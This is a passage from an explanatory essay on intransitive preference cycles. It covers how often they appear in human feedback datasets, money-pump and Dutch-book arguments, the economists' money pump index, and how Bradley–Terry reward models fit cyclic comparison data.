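A reported cycle rate therefore means little without the number of judgments behind each pair. The chance of a cycle rises as the comparisons get closer, reaching one in four for someone who is indifferent between all three options. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) similarly proves that when judges each have a random but transitive ranking, cycles are more likely if every pairwise vote is nearly tied.

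### What human feedback datasets can show

Most feedback datasets can't reveal a cycle, because the standard format has only two responses per prompt and a cycle needs at least three. A dataset with more responses may still have only one judge per prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) lists one annotator per prompt for two well-known datasets, HH and PRISM, so neither can show how several people's judgments of the same responses combine.

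Their own dataset, Community Alignment, has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, but each annotator picks only a favourite out of four responses. If we treat each choice as three wins for the favourite, A beats B whenever more people chose A than chose B. The majorities follow the order of these counts, so they are always transitive. If Condorcet's three judges answered in this format, each would choose a different favourite and the result would be a three-way tie. The cycle depends on their second and third choices, which the format does not record.

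In *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023), several volunteers independently gave full rankings of two or more replies to the same prompt. When there were at least three replies, the majority preferences between pairs of replies could form a cycle. The project merged the rankings by accepting these majority preferences from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would have completed a cycle. The merged rankings in the dataset therefore contain no cycles, and Kilcher and colleagues do not report how often the project skipped a majority preference.

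Some researchers construct cycles from existing ratings. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) uses UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. It selects responses where A beats B on one criterion, B beats C on another, and C beats A on a criterion that may differ from both. This yields four sets of 216 to 363 examples each. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses a similar construction. The ratings show that real responses involve the trade-offs needed for a cycle, but the researchers choose which criterion decides each pair, so the examples don't show how often people's overall judgments would cycle.

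There seem to be few, if any, published measurements of how often people's pooled judgments of language-model responses form cycles. A useful study would show people at least three responses to the same prompt, collect judgments on every pair, and record who made each one. With three responses and 51 judgments per pair, each prompt would need 153 judgments. Recording whole rankings would also help explain any cycle. Raheja and Pochhi report a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify the different types of annotator in a mixed group, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

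Until someone makes such measurements, the election surveys are probably the best guide for judges who broadly agree on what makes a response good. They suggest that lasting majority cycles are rare. The rate could be much higher for prompts where judges have conflicting priorities, and cycles that appear by chance will be common wherever each pair has only a few judgments.

### Why distant responses are seldom compared

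Even a dataset with many judgments per pair could miss a spectrum-style cycle, because the responses people compare are often very similar. Developers usually generate them by sampling several times from one model, or from a few models that respond similarly. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models on everyday prompts and used another language model to classify the values in their responses. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses from the same model included one that leaned towards traditional rather than secular values, and only 30% included one that emphasised economic and physical security over self-expression. In a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, people's preferences varied much more. Asking a model to write four responses at once, with diverse values, raised the shares to 60% and 53%.

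Suppose each response in the eleven-option chain adds one caveat to the one before it. Each caveat seems like a slight improvement, but x10 has so many that it is hard to read. If a model usually writes two to four caveats, labelers will mostly compare x2, x3 and x4, and will almost never see x0 beside x10.

Collecting new data during training doesn't necessarily fix this. Raheja and Pochhi describe methods that alternate between generating comparisons with the current model and training on them. If each round makes the model slightly more cautious, labelers might compare x1 with x2 in an early round and x9 with x10 in a late one. They could judge all ten steps this way, but nobody would compare x10 with x0 unless the developers brought back old responses.

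Checking a dataset's *coverage*, a common test, would not reveal this gap. Raheja and Pochhi define coverage by how well the data represent the individual responses a trained model might produce. A dataset can cover x0 and x10 well by comparing each with its neighbour many times, without ever comparing the two directly. It would then show ten majorities in favour of more caveats, but not that 90% of judges prefer x0, which has none, to x10.

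## How is a cycle exploited, and can the agent protect itself?

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first money pump in 1955. As Levy (2014) retells it in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Mr. S. can choose one of three university posts: full professor at $5,000 a year, associate professor at $5,500, or assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, but assistant to full. Rank seems to matter more to him than money when the salaries differ by $500, but less when they differ by $1,000.

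The head of department knows this and offers him a series of exchanges, each for a small consideration.

| Trade | Mr. S. gives up | Mr. S. gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant professor | Associate professor | $25 |
| 2 | Associate professor | Full professor | $50 |
| 3 | Full professor | Assistant professor | $75 |

The original story ends as the head proposes the third trade. If Mr. S. pays another $25, he is back in the post he started with and has $75 less, and the head can begin again.

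Mr. S. could escape if he would never pay anything to swap one post for another he preferred. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) rules this out by assuming that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and so would give up some amount, perhaps tiny, to have it. If even the smallest coin is more than he would pay, the exploiter can offer a trade in which he pays the coin only with some small probability.

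### Eleven fees a round

The eleven-option chain works the same way if we treat each majority as the fixed preference of a single agent. The agent starts with x0 and pays a fee to swap it for x1, another to swap x1 for x2, and so on up to x10. It then pays an eleventh fee to swap x10 for x0. With a fee of 10 cents, each round costs $1.10.

Now suppose the percentages describe how often the agent accepts. It accepts each upgrade 60% of the time and the return to x0 90% of the time, and the fee is too small to change these figures. If the exploiter makes each offer only once, the agent completes a round about once in 184 attempts. If the exploiter repeats each offer until the agent accepts, a round takes about 18 offers on average and always costs the agent eleven fees.

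But the same exploiter can also take money from an agent that tosses a coin over every offer. That agent also pays eleven fees per round, over 22 offers on average. Even an agent with consistent scores will pay if its choices are noisy. Suppose the scores rise by 0.405 at each step from x0 to x10, and the agent chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula. It accepts each upgrade 60% of the time but swaps x10 for x0 only 1.7% of the time. An exploiter who repeats each offer until the agent accepts still gets it around the loop, in about 75 offers on average.

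So an agent can lose fees without having a cycle. How often it refuses each trade is better evidence, because only the cyclic agent of the three accepts every trade in the loop more often than it refuses. But an agent that switches between transitive rankings, like the adviser who always chose the nearest meeting place, could also show that pattern.

### An agent that foresees the trades

Mr. S. loses money because he judges each trade as if it were the last. Gustafsson accepts that this version of the argument is unconvincing, since someone who falls for an exploiter's secret plan may simply be ignorant, not irrational. A convincing money pump has to work on an agent who knows every offer in advance.

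Such an agent can use *backward induction*, predicting its last choice, using that prediction to decide the choice before, and so on back to the first. Mr. S. prefers the full professorship (A) to the associate professorship (B), B to the assistant professorship (C), and C to A. This time he starts with A and pays a fee only on the last trade. He still prefers A minus the fee (A⁻) to B, and he prefers C to A⁻.

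The head will offer C for A, then B for C, then A⁻ for B, and will stop as soon as Mr. S. refuses.

- At the third offer, Mr. S. would take A⁻, because he prefers it to B.
- At the second, accepting B would therefore lead to A⁻. He prefers C, so he would refuse.
- At the first, accepting C means keeping C. He prefers it to A, so he accepts.

He makes one trade, pays nothing and ends with the assistant professorship.

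For some years many philosophers took this to show that foresight stops the pump. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, says he had argued for this view himself before he found a counterexample in 1997. It uses a persistent exploiter, who repeats any offer the agent refuses, up to a fixed total of three offers. Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, explains that refusing the first trade then no longer guarantees that the agent keeps what it has, because it might accept later.

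The table shows what Mr. S. would end up with, depending on what he holds and how many offers remain.

| He holds | One offer left | Two offers left | Three offers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | B | A⁻ |
| B | A⁻ | | |
| C | B | A⁻ | |

With one offer left, he accepts because he always prefers what is offered to what he has. If he holds A with two offers left, accepting C means he will swap it for B at the last offer, while refusing means he will end with C. He prefers B to C, so he accepts. The other entries follow similarly. At the start, accepting C leads to A⁻ and refusing leads to B. He prefers A⁻, so he accepts and goes on to make all three trades. Although he looks ahead correctly at every point, he still pays for a post he could have kept for free.

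When Mr. S. decides about the first offer, he assumes that he would go on choosing rationally if he refused it. But his reasoning also implies that refusing would be irrational, and it is not obvious that someone who has just acted irrationally should trust himself to choose well afterward.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the problem with a pump that asks for the money first. Mr. S. holds A, and accepting any of these offers ends the series:

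1. He pays a fee and keeps A.
2. He swaps A for B.
3. He swaps A for C.

At the third offer, he would take C, which he prefers to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave him with C, and he prefers B to C, so he would take B. Refusing the first offer would leave him with B, and he prefers A⁻ to B, so he accepts the first offer and pays the fee. He could keep A without paying by refusing all three offers, but he knows he would accept the second.

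Every choice that backward induction recommends here ends the series, so the argument doesn't need to assume that Mr. S. would stay rational after an irrational choice. If it were rational to refuse the first offer, he would still be rational at the second. He would then take B, because refusing again leads to C, which is no better. But B is worse than A⁻, so refusing the first offer is not rational.

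The upfront pump works for a loop of any length. An agent holding x0 in the eleven-option chain can first pay a fee to keep x0. If it refuses, the exploiter offers x10 for x0, then x9, and so on down to x1. The agent would take x1 at the last offer. Knowing this, it would take x2 at the offer before that, and by the same reasoning x3 before that, and so on back to x10. At the start it is therefore choosing between x0 minus a fee and x10, so it pays. An agent that judges each trade alone loses eleven fees per round, while an agent that plans ahead loses one fee and makes no trades.

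Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also describe a version in which the agent pays more than a million dollars at the first offer. Each option in the series costs one cent more than the one the agent would otherwise get, so the series contains about a hundred million offers. The agent's preferences must also stay the same however much it would have to pay. It is hard to believe that anyone choosing between professorships would have such fixed preferences, so the small upfront pump is more persuasive.

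### Making a plan and keeping to it

Mr. S. would keep A without paying anything if he decided at the start to refuse all three offers and then did so. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this *resolute choice*. The difficulty comes at the third offer, when Mr. S. can swap A for C, which he prefers, for free.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson considers several ways Mr. S. might keep to his plan and rejects them all as defences of cyclic preferences. If Mr. S. refuses C while still preferring it, he acts against his own preference, which already takes account of everything he cares about. If making the plan changes his preferences, so that he now prefers A to C, he avoids exploitation only by giving up the cycle. If making the plan leaves him unable to accept C, he has used an option to bind himself that the original problem did not include.

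He might instead care about the plan itself, or about not being exploited, and so prefer keeping A as planned to taking C and breaking the plan. Gustafsson replies that this gives weight to something that no longer matters. At the last offer in the first pump with foresight, for example, Mr. S. has to choose between B and A⁻. He can no longer have A for nothing, and Gustafsson thinks it irrational to turn down the better of the two remaining options because of a lost opportunity.

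Rabinowicz agrees that a resolute agent can't be exploited. He argues only that rationality doesn't require resolve, because whether an action is rational depends on the agent's situation when it acts. He also distinguishes *benign* cycles, in which at least one option is worth choosing when all of them are available, from *vicious* cycles, in which none is. An agent with a vicious cycle would have no acceptable plan, even if it wanted to make one.

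These replies are much less persuasive to someone who only wants an agent to stop losing money. A developer can install a lock, and whether the lock counts as part of the original decision problem doesn't affect how much money the agent loses.

### Memory and refusal

Gustafsson assumes that only the options still ahead should affect a choice. An agent with a record of its trades could drop this assumption and follow a rule such as "never pay for something you have already given up". The rule stops the eleven-option pump before the first round ends. But by then the agent has paid ten fees and is stuck with x10, which it likes much less than the x0 it started with.

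A better rule is to refuse any option worse than something the agent has already held. If the agent prefers the later option in all 44 pairs that the example leaves open, this rule lets it trade up from x0 to x9. It then refuses x10, because it prefers x0, which it has already held. The agent has paid nine fees, and it prefers x9 to everything it held before.

This rule also stops the upfront pump. The agent refuses to pay a fee to keep x0, because x0 minus a fee is worse than the x0 it already holds. It also refuses x10, and then swaps x0 for x9 at no cost. A rule against buying back what it has given up would not have helped, because the exploiter asks for the fee before the agent has given anything up.

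The agent could also refuse to trade with the exploiter. The philosopher Frederic Schick pointed out that someone who sees where the trades are leading can stop. This works if the agent can recognise the exploiter, but each of the ten upgrades in the chain looks like an ordinary sale, in which a customer pays a little for something better. An agent that refused all such offers would be safe but would miss every worthwhile improvement.

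### Is an exploitable agent irrational?

Even if every defence failed, it would not follow that cyclic preferences are irrational. Rabinowicz thinks a cyclic agent with foresight can lose money to his persistent exploiter, but that if cyclic preferences are irrational, a different argument is needed to show it.

Gustafsson connects the claims with a principle that there is no luck in rationality. On this principle, preferences that would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation are irrational in every situation, even when there is no exploiter, so it doesn't matter how unlikely the pump is. He also answers the objection that Mr. S.'s first choice in the upfront pump is sensible, given what Mr. S. expects to do later. Gustafsson agrees that the choice is sensible but says the fault lies in the preferences that make it so.

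David Lewis made a similar point about bets, in a passage that Levy quotes. A person who could be swindled in this way holds two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, even though swindlers are rare and anyone who meets one can walk away. On this view, the loss of money only illustrates an existing fault.

In an earlier paper, Gustafsson tried to show that fault without any trades. Mr. S. must pick one of the three posts, and whichever he picks, he prefers another. Levy replies that preferences between pairs need not settle a choice among three. In an example he takes from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. Maurice thinks it cowardly to stay at home when the alternative is mountaineering. When all three are available, he can happily choose Rome, because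 choosing Rome over the mountains seems cultured to him.

Whether Maurice has a cycle depends on whether staying at home as a coward and staying at home without cowardice count as different outcomes. Broome warns that if we could always redescribe outcomes in this way, no pattern of choices would ever count as cyclic. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. That restriction seems sensible, but it means that the pump alone doesn't settle whether Maurice has a cycle. Someone who accepts Temkin's view that the right way to judge an option depends on the alternative will reach a different answer about which outcomes to distinguish.

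Another objection is that money pumps prove too much, because an endless series of offers can exploit anyone. Suppose an exploiter pays the agent a little more each time it accepts an offer, but if it never stops accepting, it has to give all the money back and pay a penalty. Each acceptance looks like a gain, even to an agent whose only preference is for more money. Gustafsson answers that foresight does protect the agent in this case. If rationality required it to accept every later offer, accepting the first would lead to the penalty, so it should refuse the first. Rationality therefore can't require it to accept them all.

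### Pumping an agent with no strict cycle

The coffee drinker from the first section has intransitive preferences but no strict cycle. Of her plain, medium and sweet cups, the only two she can tell apart are plain and sweet, and she prefers plain. She won't pay to move to a neighbouring cup because she can't tell it from the one she has.

An exploiter can instead pay her one cent to take medium in place of plain, which she will accept because she can't taste any difference. For another cent, she will take sweet in place of medium. If getting back from sweet to plain is worth ten cents to her, the exploiter charges her ten cents and makes a profit of eight. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* uses small costs in this way to turn ties into strict preferences.

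The method assumes that any small bonus breaks a tie, which is a mild form of transitivity. Gustafsson therefore gives a second method that uses lotteries. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and the drinker thinks each is possible.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Plain | Sweet | Medium |
| Lottery 2 | Sweet | Medium | Plain |
| Lottery 3 | Medium | Plain | Sweet |

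In event 1, lottery 1 gives her plain and lottery 2 gives her sweet, and she prefers plain. In the other two events, the cups taste the same to her. By a *dominance* principle, one lottery is better than another if it is at least as good in every event and better in at least one that might happen. So she should prefer lottery 1 to lottery 2, and for the same reason lottery 2 to lottery 3, and lottery 3 to lottery 1. She now has a strict cycle, so the upfront pump applies to her.

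The result looks odd if the three events are equally likely, because each lottery then gives her a one in three chance of each cup. Someone who cares only about those chances would be indifferent between the lotteries. One could defend the drinker by rejecting dominance for people with intransitive tastes.

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, accepts dominance but argues that the lotteries required for the argument may not exist. An agent might think one of the events is impossible, whatever odds the exploiter states. Its preferences might also depend on which event happens. Mongin imagines a climber who doesn't know how fit he will be next year. If he is very fit, three mountains will all seem equally dull, and if he is unfit, equally horrendous. He will prefer one to another only if his fitness is fair, and then only between the highest and the lowest. One strict preference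 in one event is not enough to produce a cycle among lotteries. Mongin concludes that the extension is valid but doesn't cover every case.

### Incomplete preferences

An agent may also find two options incommensurable, as Handfield's subject does with flu and migraine. Suppose the agent finds an apple and an orange incommensurable, so that charging a small fee for either one doesn't lead it to prefer the other.

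An exploiter might offer the agent an orange for its apple, then offer the apple back in return for the orange and a fee. The agent may accept both trades, but its preferences don't require it to accept either. If it stops after the first, the exploiter has swapped one fruit for another and earned nothing. Incompleteness blocks the ordinary money pump in this way. In the eleven-option chain, an agent with preference gaps at two of the steps would have no reason to pay a fee at the first gap it reached.

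Gustafsson builds a more elaborate pump for an agent that is cautious, meaning that it avoids a choice that risks something worse and offers no prospect of anything better. The agent holds the apple, and accepting any offer ends the series:

1. It pays one fee and keeps the apple.
2. It pays two fees and keeps the apple.
3. It swaps the apple for the orange.
4. It swaps the apple for the orange and pays a fee.

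At the fourth offer, the agent might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer therefore risks leaving it with the orange minus a fee, and at best leaves it with the apple, which it does not prefer to the orange. Being cautious, it would take the orange at the third offer. At the second offer, it therefore has to choose between the apple minus two fees and the orange, and it could choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks paying two fees and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to the apple minus one fee. So the agent accepts the first offer and ends up with the apple it started with, minus one fee.

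A mild form of resolve stops this pump. The agent plans to refuse every offer, and departs from a plan only if it *prefers* to. Here it never prefers to, because it prefers none of these offers to the apple. Gustafsson grants that his argument fails if rationality requires an agent to keep its plans in this way, but replies that an agent with no preference either way isn't irrational to depart from its plan. Even if he is right, the agent still has a policy that loses nothing and never goes against its preferences. An agent with cyclic preferences has no such policy, since it must at some point turn down something it prefers. Incompleteness is therefore a much better practical defence than resolve in the face of a cycle.

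### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's own odds, that together guarantee a loss. Gustafsson describes a Dutch-book argument as a money-pump argument about probabilities and traces the idea to Frank Ramsey.

Suppose an agent thinks that rain tomorrow is 60% likely and that no rain is 50% likely. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. If a bookmaker sells it both tickets, the agent spends $1.10 and collects $1 whether or not it rains. If its two probabilities were instead 40% and 50%, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from it for 90 cents, and the agent would have to pay out $1.

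The Dutch-book theorem generalises the example. If the prices at which an agent will buy or sell bets violate the laws of probability, some finite set of those bets guarantees it a loss. By the converse theorem, no finite set of such bets guarantees a loss if the agent's prices obey those laws. This is because, by the agent's own probabilities, every bet at its stated price has an average gain of zero, and so does any finite set of them. A set that lost money in every case would have an average gain below zero.

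This is a different fault from a preference cycle. The agent in the example gives each ticket a single price, which puts the tickets in a transitive order, but the two prices add up to more than the pair can pay. Mr. S. has cyclic preferences without facing any uncertainty, and his probabilities about the weather could be flawless. Giving every option one score therefore removes cycles but does not make an agent's probabilities coherent. A bookmaker can also sell both tickets at once, while a money pump needs a series of trades, so foresight and memory matter more for a money pump.

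### What inconsistency costs shoppers

Economists have used the money pump to measure, in money, how inconsistent a shopper's choices are. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) gives an example with two goods, which could be apples and loaves of bread.

| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | She buys | She pays | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
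| 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 apple, 2 loaves | $5 | $4 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 apples, 1 loaf | $5 | $4 |

In each of the two weeks, the shopper passes over a cheaper basket that she buys in the other week, when it is more expensive. Someone who bought each basket in the week it was cheaper and sold it to her in the week it was more expensive would make $2. She could have saved that $2 herself by buying the two baskets in the opposite order.

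Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, define the *money pump index* as this profit divided by what the shopper spent, which here is $2 out of $10, or 20%. For a loop of purchases, where the shopper bought basket xₖ at prices pₖ, the index is

$$\text{MPI} = \frac{\sum_k p_k \cdot (x_k - x_{k+1})}{\sum_k p_k \cdot x_k},$$

and the basket after the last one is the first. The index counts only loops in which the shopper could have afforded the next basket each time, and in which at least one of those baskets was strictly cheaper than the one she bought.

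This condition excludes some innocent cases. Lanier and colleagues describe a shopper who buys one of each good when both cost $1, and two of each at a festival when both cost $2. An arbitrageur could make $2 from her by losing $2 in the first period and gaining $4 in the second. But she may simply want more festive food at the festival, and she couldn't have bought the larger basket for the $2 she spent the first time, so the index excludes her case.

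Echenique and colleagues applied the index to the supermarket purchases of 494 American households between 1991 and 1993, grouped into 26 four-week periods. They found inconsistent loops for 396 households, and 395 of them had a loop between just two periods. The index averaged about 6% of the money spent, or $12.80 of a typical monthly food bill of $213.

That figure may overstate how inconsistent the households were. The data contain shelf prices, but some shoppers used coupons that the researchers could not fully observe. When Echenique and colleagues tested whether price errors of this size could explain the cycles, they could not reject that explanation for any household. Their test is weak by design, but it rejected the explanation in 5% of cases only when they assumed errors a fifth as large. The 6% is also a hypothetical loss, since nobody was buying groceries when they were cheap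 and reselling them to these households when prices rose.

The index is hard to calculate because 26 periods can form about 4 × 10²⁵ different loops. Echenique and colleagues looked only at loops of up to four periods. Smeulders and colleagues later showed that computing the exact average over all loops is *NP-hard*, meaning that no known method can do it quickly for every large dataset.

*Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) estimates the average by sampling. The method puts a household's 26 periods in a random order, checks 625 loops that are easy to read off that order, and repeats this with new orders about 1,200 times for a typical household. Short loops come up more often than long ones, so Kader gives them less weight. The resulting average is 6.07%, compared with 6.10% from the short loops alone, so the original shortcut of using only short loops made almost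 no difference for these households.

Kader notes that the method would struggle if a dataset's only inconsistencies were in long loops. In an extreme case, the record would contain only the eleven comparisons in the eleven-option chain. A search for loops of up to four options would then find nothing, and by Kader's formula a random order of the eleven options would reveal the loop about once in 3.6 million attempts.

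### What an exploiter needs in practice

The basic pump works only if the exploiter can keep making offers. One pass through the chain earns at most eleven fees, so small fees are worth collecting only if the exploiter can go round many times or repeat the trades with many copies of the agent. The exploiter must also be able to supply every option. If another seller offers x0 at a lower price to an agent holding x10, the exploiter loses the most profitable trade in the loop.

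An exploiter who controls the order of the offers makes money faster, but the agent loses some money even without that control. Suppose a broker offers the agent one of the other ten options at random each time and charges a fee for every trade. Suppose also that the agent always follows its preferences, and prefers the later option in the 44 open pairs. On average, the agent goes round the loop once every 21 offers or so and pays about four fees each time. An exploiter who chose the order would collect eleven fees in eleven offers. This agent would keep paying the broker forever, whereas an agent with the same preferences except that it preferred x10 to x0 would reach x10 after about three trades and never pay again.

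The exploiter has to know the cycle to choose the order of its offers. If an agent accepts each upgrade only 60% of the time, the exploiter must ask about a hundred questions on each step to be fairly sure that the agent isn't choosing at random, or roughly a thousand for all ten steps. An exploiter who can question another copy of the same software can ask them all before making any offers.

Exploiting a cycle also requires that the agent judge each offer alone. A person who had paid for ten upgrades would probably notice being asked to pay for the first option again, but a purchasing program that keeps no record of earlier requests cannot detect the repetition. A later section covers trading tests on language models, whose results depend heavily on whether the model has access to its earlier trades.

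## What does a single reward score do with a cycle in its training data?

A money pump works on an agent that will trade its way back to an option it gave up. An agent that always moves to the higher-scoring option never does this, because every trade raises its score. Following a scalar reward model therefore protects an agent from money pumps even when the training data contains a cycle, but the model's scores must contradict some of the judgments in that data. Which judgments they contradict depends heavily on how often people compared each pair.

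### Score differences around a loop add to zero

Suppose a model gives three responses the fixed scores r(A), r(B) and r(C). Going once round the loop,

$$\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)+\big(r(B)-r(C)\big)+\big(r(C)-r(A)\big)=0,$$

because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The same cancellation happens in a loop of any length. In a preference cycle every difference would have to be positive, and positive numbers can't add to zero. So fixed scores can't produce a cycle.

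The data need not obey this rule. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, call the total of the log-odds around a loop its *cycle sum*. In the Condorcet data, each option beats the next two-thirds of the time, which gives odds of 2 and log-odds of log 2. The cycle sum is therefore 3 log 2, or about 2.08. In the eleven-option chain, the ten steps contribute 0.405 each and the preference for x0 over x10 contributes 2.197, so the cycle sum is about 6.25.

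A cycle sum can differ from zero even when the majorities are transitive. The second adviser's choices of 90%, 90% and 70%, which no three scores could fit, have a cycle sum of about 3.55.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves the converse, that if every loop has a cycle sum of zero, one score per option fits all the percentages exactly. Each option's score is the sum of the log-odds along a chain of comparisons from a starting option, whose score is set to 0. Any two chains to the same option form a loop, and because the loop sums to zero, both chains give the same score.

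Real votes seem to fail the test, though not by much. Xing analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The part of the voting pattern that no set of scores could fit was 4.2% of the total, measured by squared log-odds. Sampling noise alone would produce about 2.5% on average, and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty. These votes compare whole models across many prompts, so we can't infer from them how large the cycle sums are among responses to a single prompt.

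### How the fit settles a three-way cycle

Training still produces scores when the data have a non-zero cycle sum. At the best Bradley–Terry fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number in the data. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to an option's score is its actual wins minus its predicted wins, so if the two differed, moving the score up or down would improve the fit.

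Suppose people compare all three pairs in the Condorcet data equally often. Each option wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one-third with the other, so it wins half overall. Only equal scores predict that, so the model gives each option a 50% chance of winning in every pair. From its scores, we couldn't tell this group of people from one that was indifferent between all three options.

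The tie depends on equal sampling. If people compare A with B twice as often as they compare the other pairs, the fit ranks A first, C second and B last. This agrees with the majority for A over B but contradicts the majorities for B over C and for C over A. The ranking A, B, C would contradict only the majority for C over A. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that Bradley–Terry training minimises the average mismatch between the predicted and actual percentages, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. This doesn't always minimise the number of majorities reversed.

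### The eleven-option chain

Now suppose people compare only neighbours in the chain, and each response beats the one before it 60% of the time. This dataset has no loop, so scores can fit it perfectly. Each score is 0.405 higher than the last, which puts x10 above x0 by 4.05. The model therefore predicts that x10 beats x0 about 98% of the time, but when people compare the two directly, x10 wins only 10% of the time.

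More judgments on the same steps would not correct the prediction. With 100 judgments per step, sampling error would usually leave it between 94% and 99.5%, and further judgments would only bring it closer to 98%. The prediction is wrong because the reward model extrapolates from those steps to a pair that nobody compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a reward model's extrapolation as "learned rather than observed".

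Adding direct comparisons of x0 and x10 completes the cycle, so no set of scores can fit all the comparisons exactly. Suppose people compare each of the ten neighbouring pairs *m* times for every time they compare x0 with x10.

Each response from x1 to x9 wins half of its comparisons, because it beats one neighbour 60% of the time and the other 40%. The model can match this only if the gap to the score below equals the gap to the score above. All ten gaps are therefore the same size. Call that size *s*, and count it as negative if the scores fall along the chain. Write σ(z) for 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the Bradley–Terry chance of winning with a lead of z. For every direct comparison, x10 wins 0.6*m* times against x9 and 0.1 times against x0. Setting its predicted wins equal to its actual wins gives

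$$m\,\sigma(s)+\sigma(10s)=0.6m+0.1.$$

The scores are level when s = 0. Both chances on the left are then 0.5, so 0.5m + 0.5 = 0.6m + 0.1, and

$$m=\frac{0.5-0.1}{0.6-0.5}=4.$$

If *m* is above 4, the scores rise from x0 to x10. If it is below 4, they fall.

| Comparisons of each step per direct comparison | Direct comparisons as a share of the data | Predicted: each response beats the one before | Predicted: x10 beats x0 |
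|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 11 | 47% | 23% |
| 4 | 1 in 41 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 1 in 101 | 53% | 78% |
| 100 | 1 in 1,001 | 59% | 98% |
| No direct comparisons | None | 60% | 98% |
| *What people said* | | *60%* | *10%* |

The same people with the same opinions can therefore produce a model that ranks x0 first or one that ranks x10 first, and neither result comes from an argument about which judgments are mistaken. At m = 1, the model's ranking contradicts all ten steps, though a ranking of x0 first, then x10, x9 and so on down to x1 would contradict only one 60% majority. At m = 10, the model's ranking contradicts the 90% majority, the strongest in the data.

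The switching point doesn't depend on the length of the chain. With a hundred steps and the same percentages, it is still at m = 4, but only 1 in 401 comparisons is then direct. A fairly small number of direct comparisons can therefore correct the ranking, but ordinary data collection seldom includes them because a model's responses to the same prompt tend to be similar.

An agent that follows these scores is safe from the eleven-fee loop, but a seller can still exploit it. If the scores rise from x0 to x10, the agent will pay for each upgrade as long as the fee is worth less to it than the gain in score. It then stops at x10 and refuses to go back. Training a language model to produce high-scoring responses leads it in the same direction, even without an exploiter.

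This error is also harder to notice than a cycle, which anyone can find by testing the agent on every pair and seeing that its choices contradict one another. The scalar model's choices are consistent, so we can detect its error only by asking people to compare the two ends of its ranking.

### Ranking by average wins

If people compare every pair of responses equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks the responses by *Borda count*, which is a response's average chance of winning against the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning*, assuming unlimited data and a model that can give every response its own score.

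If A has a higher score than B, the model predicts that A wins more than half of its comparisons with B and does better than B against each of the other responses. It therefore predicts more wins overall for A than for B. Since predicted wins equal actual wins, A must also have won more often in the data.

For the eleven-option chain, the outcome depends on the 44 pairs the example doesn't specify. If people prefer the later response 60% of the time in all of them, x9 ranks first, averaging 5.8 wins when compared once with each of the other ten. x8 averages 5.6, x10 averages 5.5, and x0 averages only 4.5. The model still ranks x10 above x0, even though their direct comparison appears in the training data as often as any other.

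But people's preference for the later response might weaken and reverse as the responses get further apart, as it did for many of the people who chose between Tversky's gambles. Suppose the log-odds fall evenly from 0.405 between neighbours to −2.197 between the ends. Then x0 averages 6.8 wins and x10 averages 3.2, and the model ranks x0 first and x10 last. This second pattern seems closer to a spectrum argument, since the conflict builds up gradually. If so, comparing all the pairs would usually protect against drifting to x10, but it would also mean rejecting every small step.

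Borda count can also go against a majority when there is no cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people. Two rank red above green and green above blue, and the other three rank blue above red and red above green. Counting every pairwise win gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red ranks first even though three of the five people like blue best. If green were not an option, blue would beat red by three votes to two.

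Xing gives an example with a more worrying cause, assuming that A is the best response but that its advantages are hard to see. A beats both B and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time. With 100 comparisons per pair, B has 128 wins and A has 120, so B ranks first even though most people prefer A to each of the others. A response with a subtle but important merit could therefore lose to one that wins its easy comparisons by a wide margin. Here too the cycle sum is not zero, even though the majority preferences are transitive.

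Liu and colleagues prove that training on rewards need not select a response that beats every other response. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) identifies a case where it does. If each pair has a single label, or if developers first replace a pair's several labels with the majority's choice, every pair counts as one complete win or loss. The fitted rewards then rank responses by how many others they beat, which is known as the Copeland rule. A response that beats all the others comes first, so blue would win the vote on colours.

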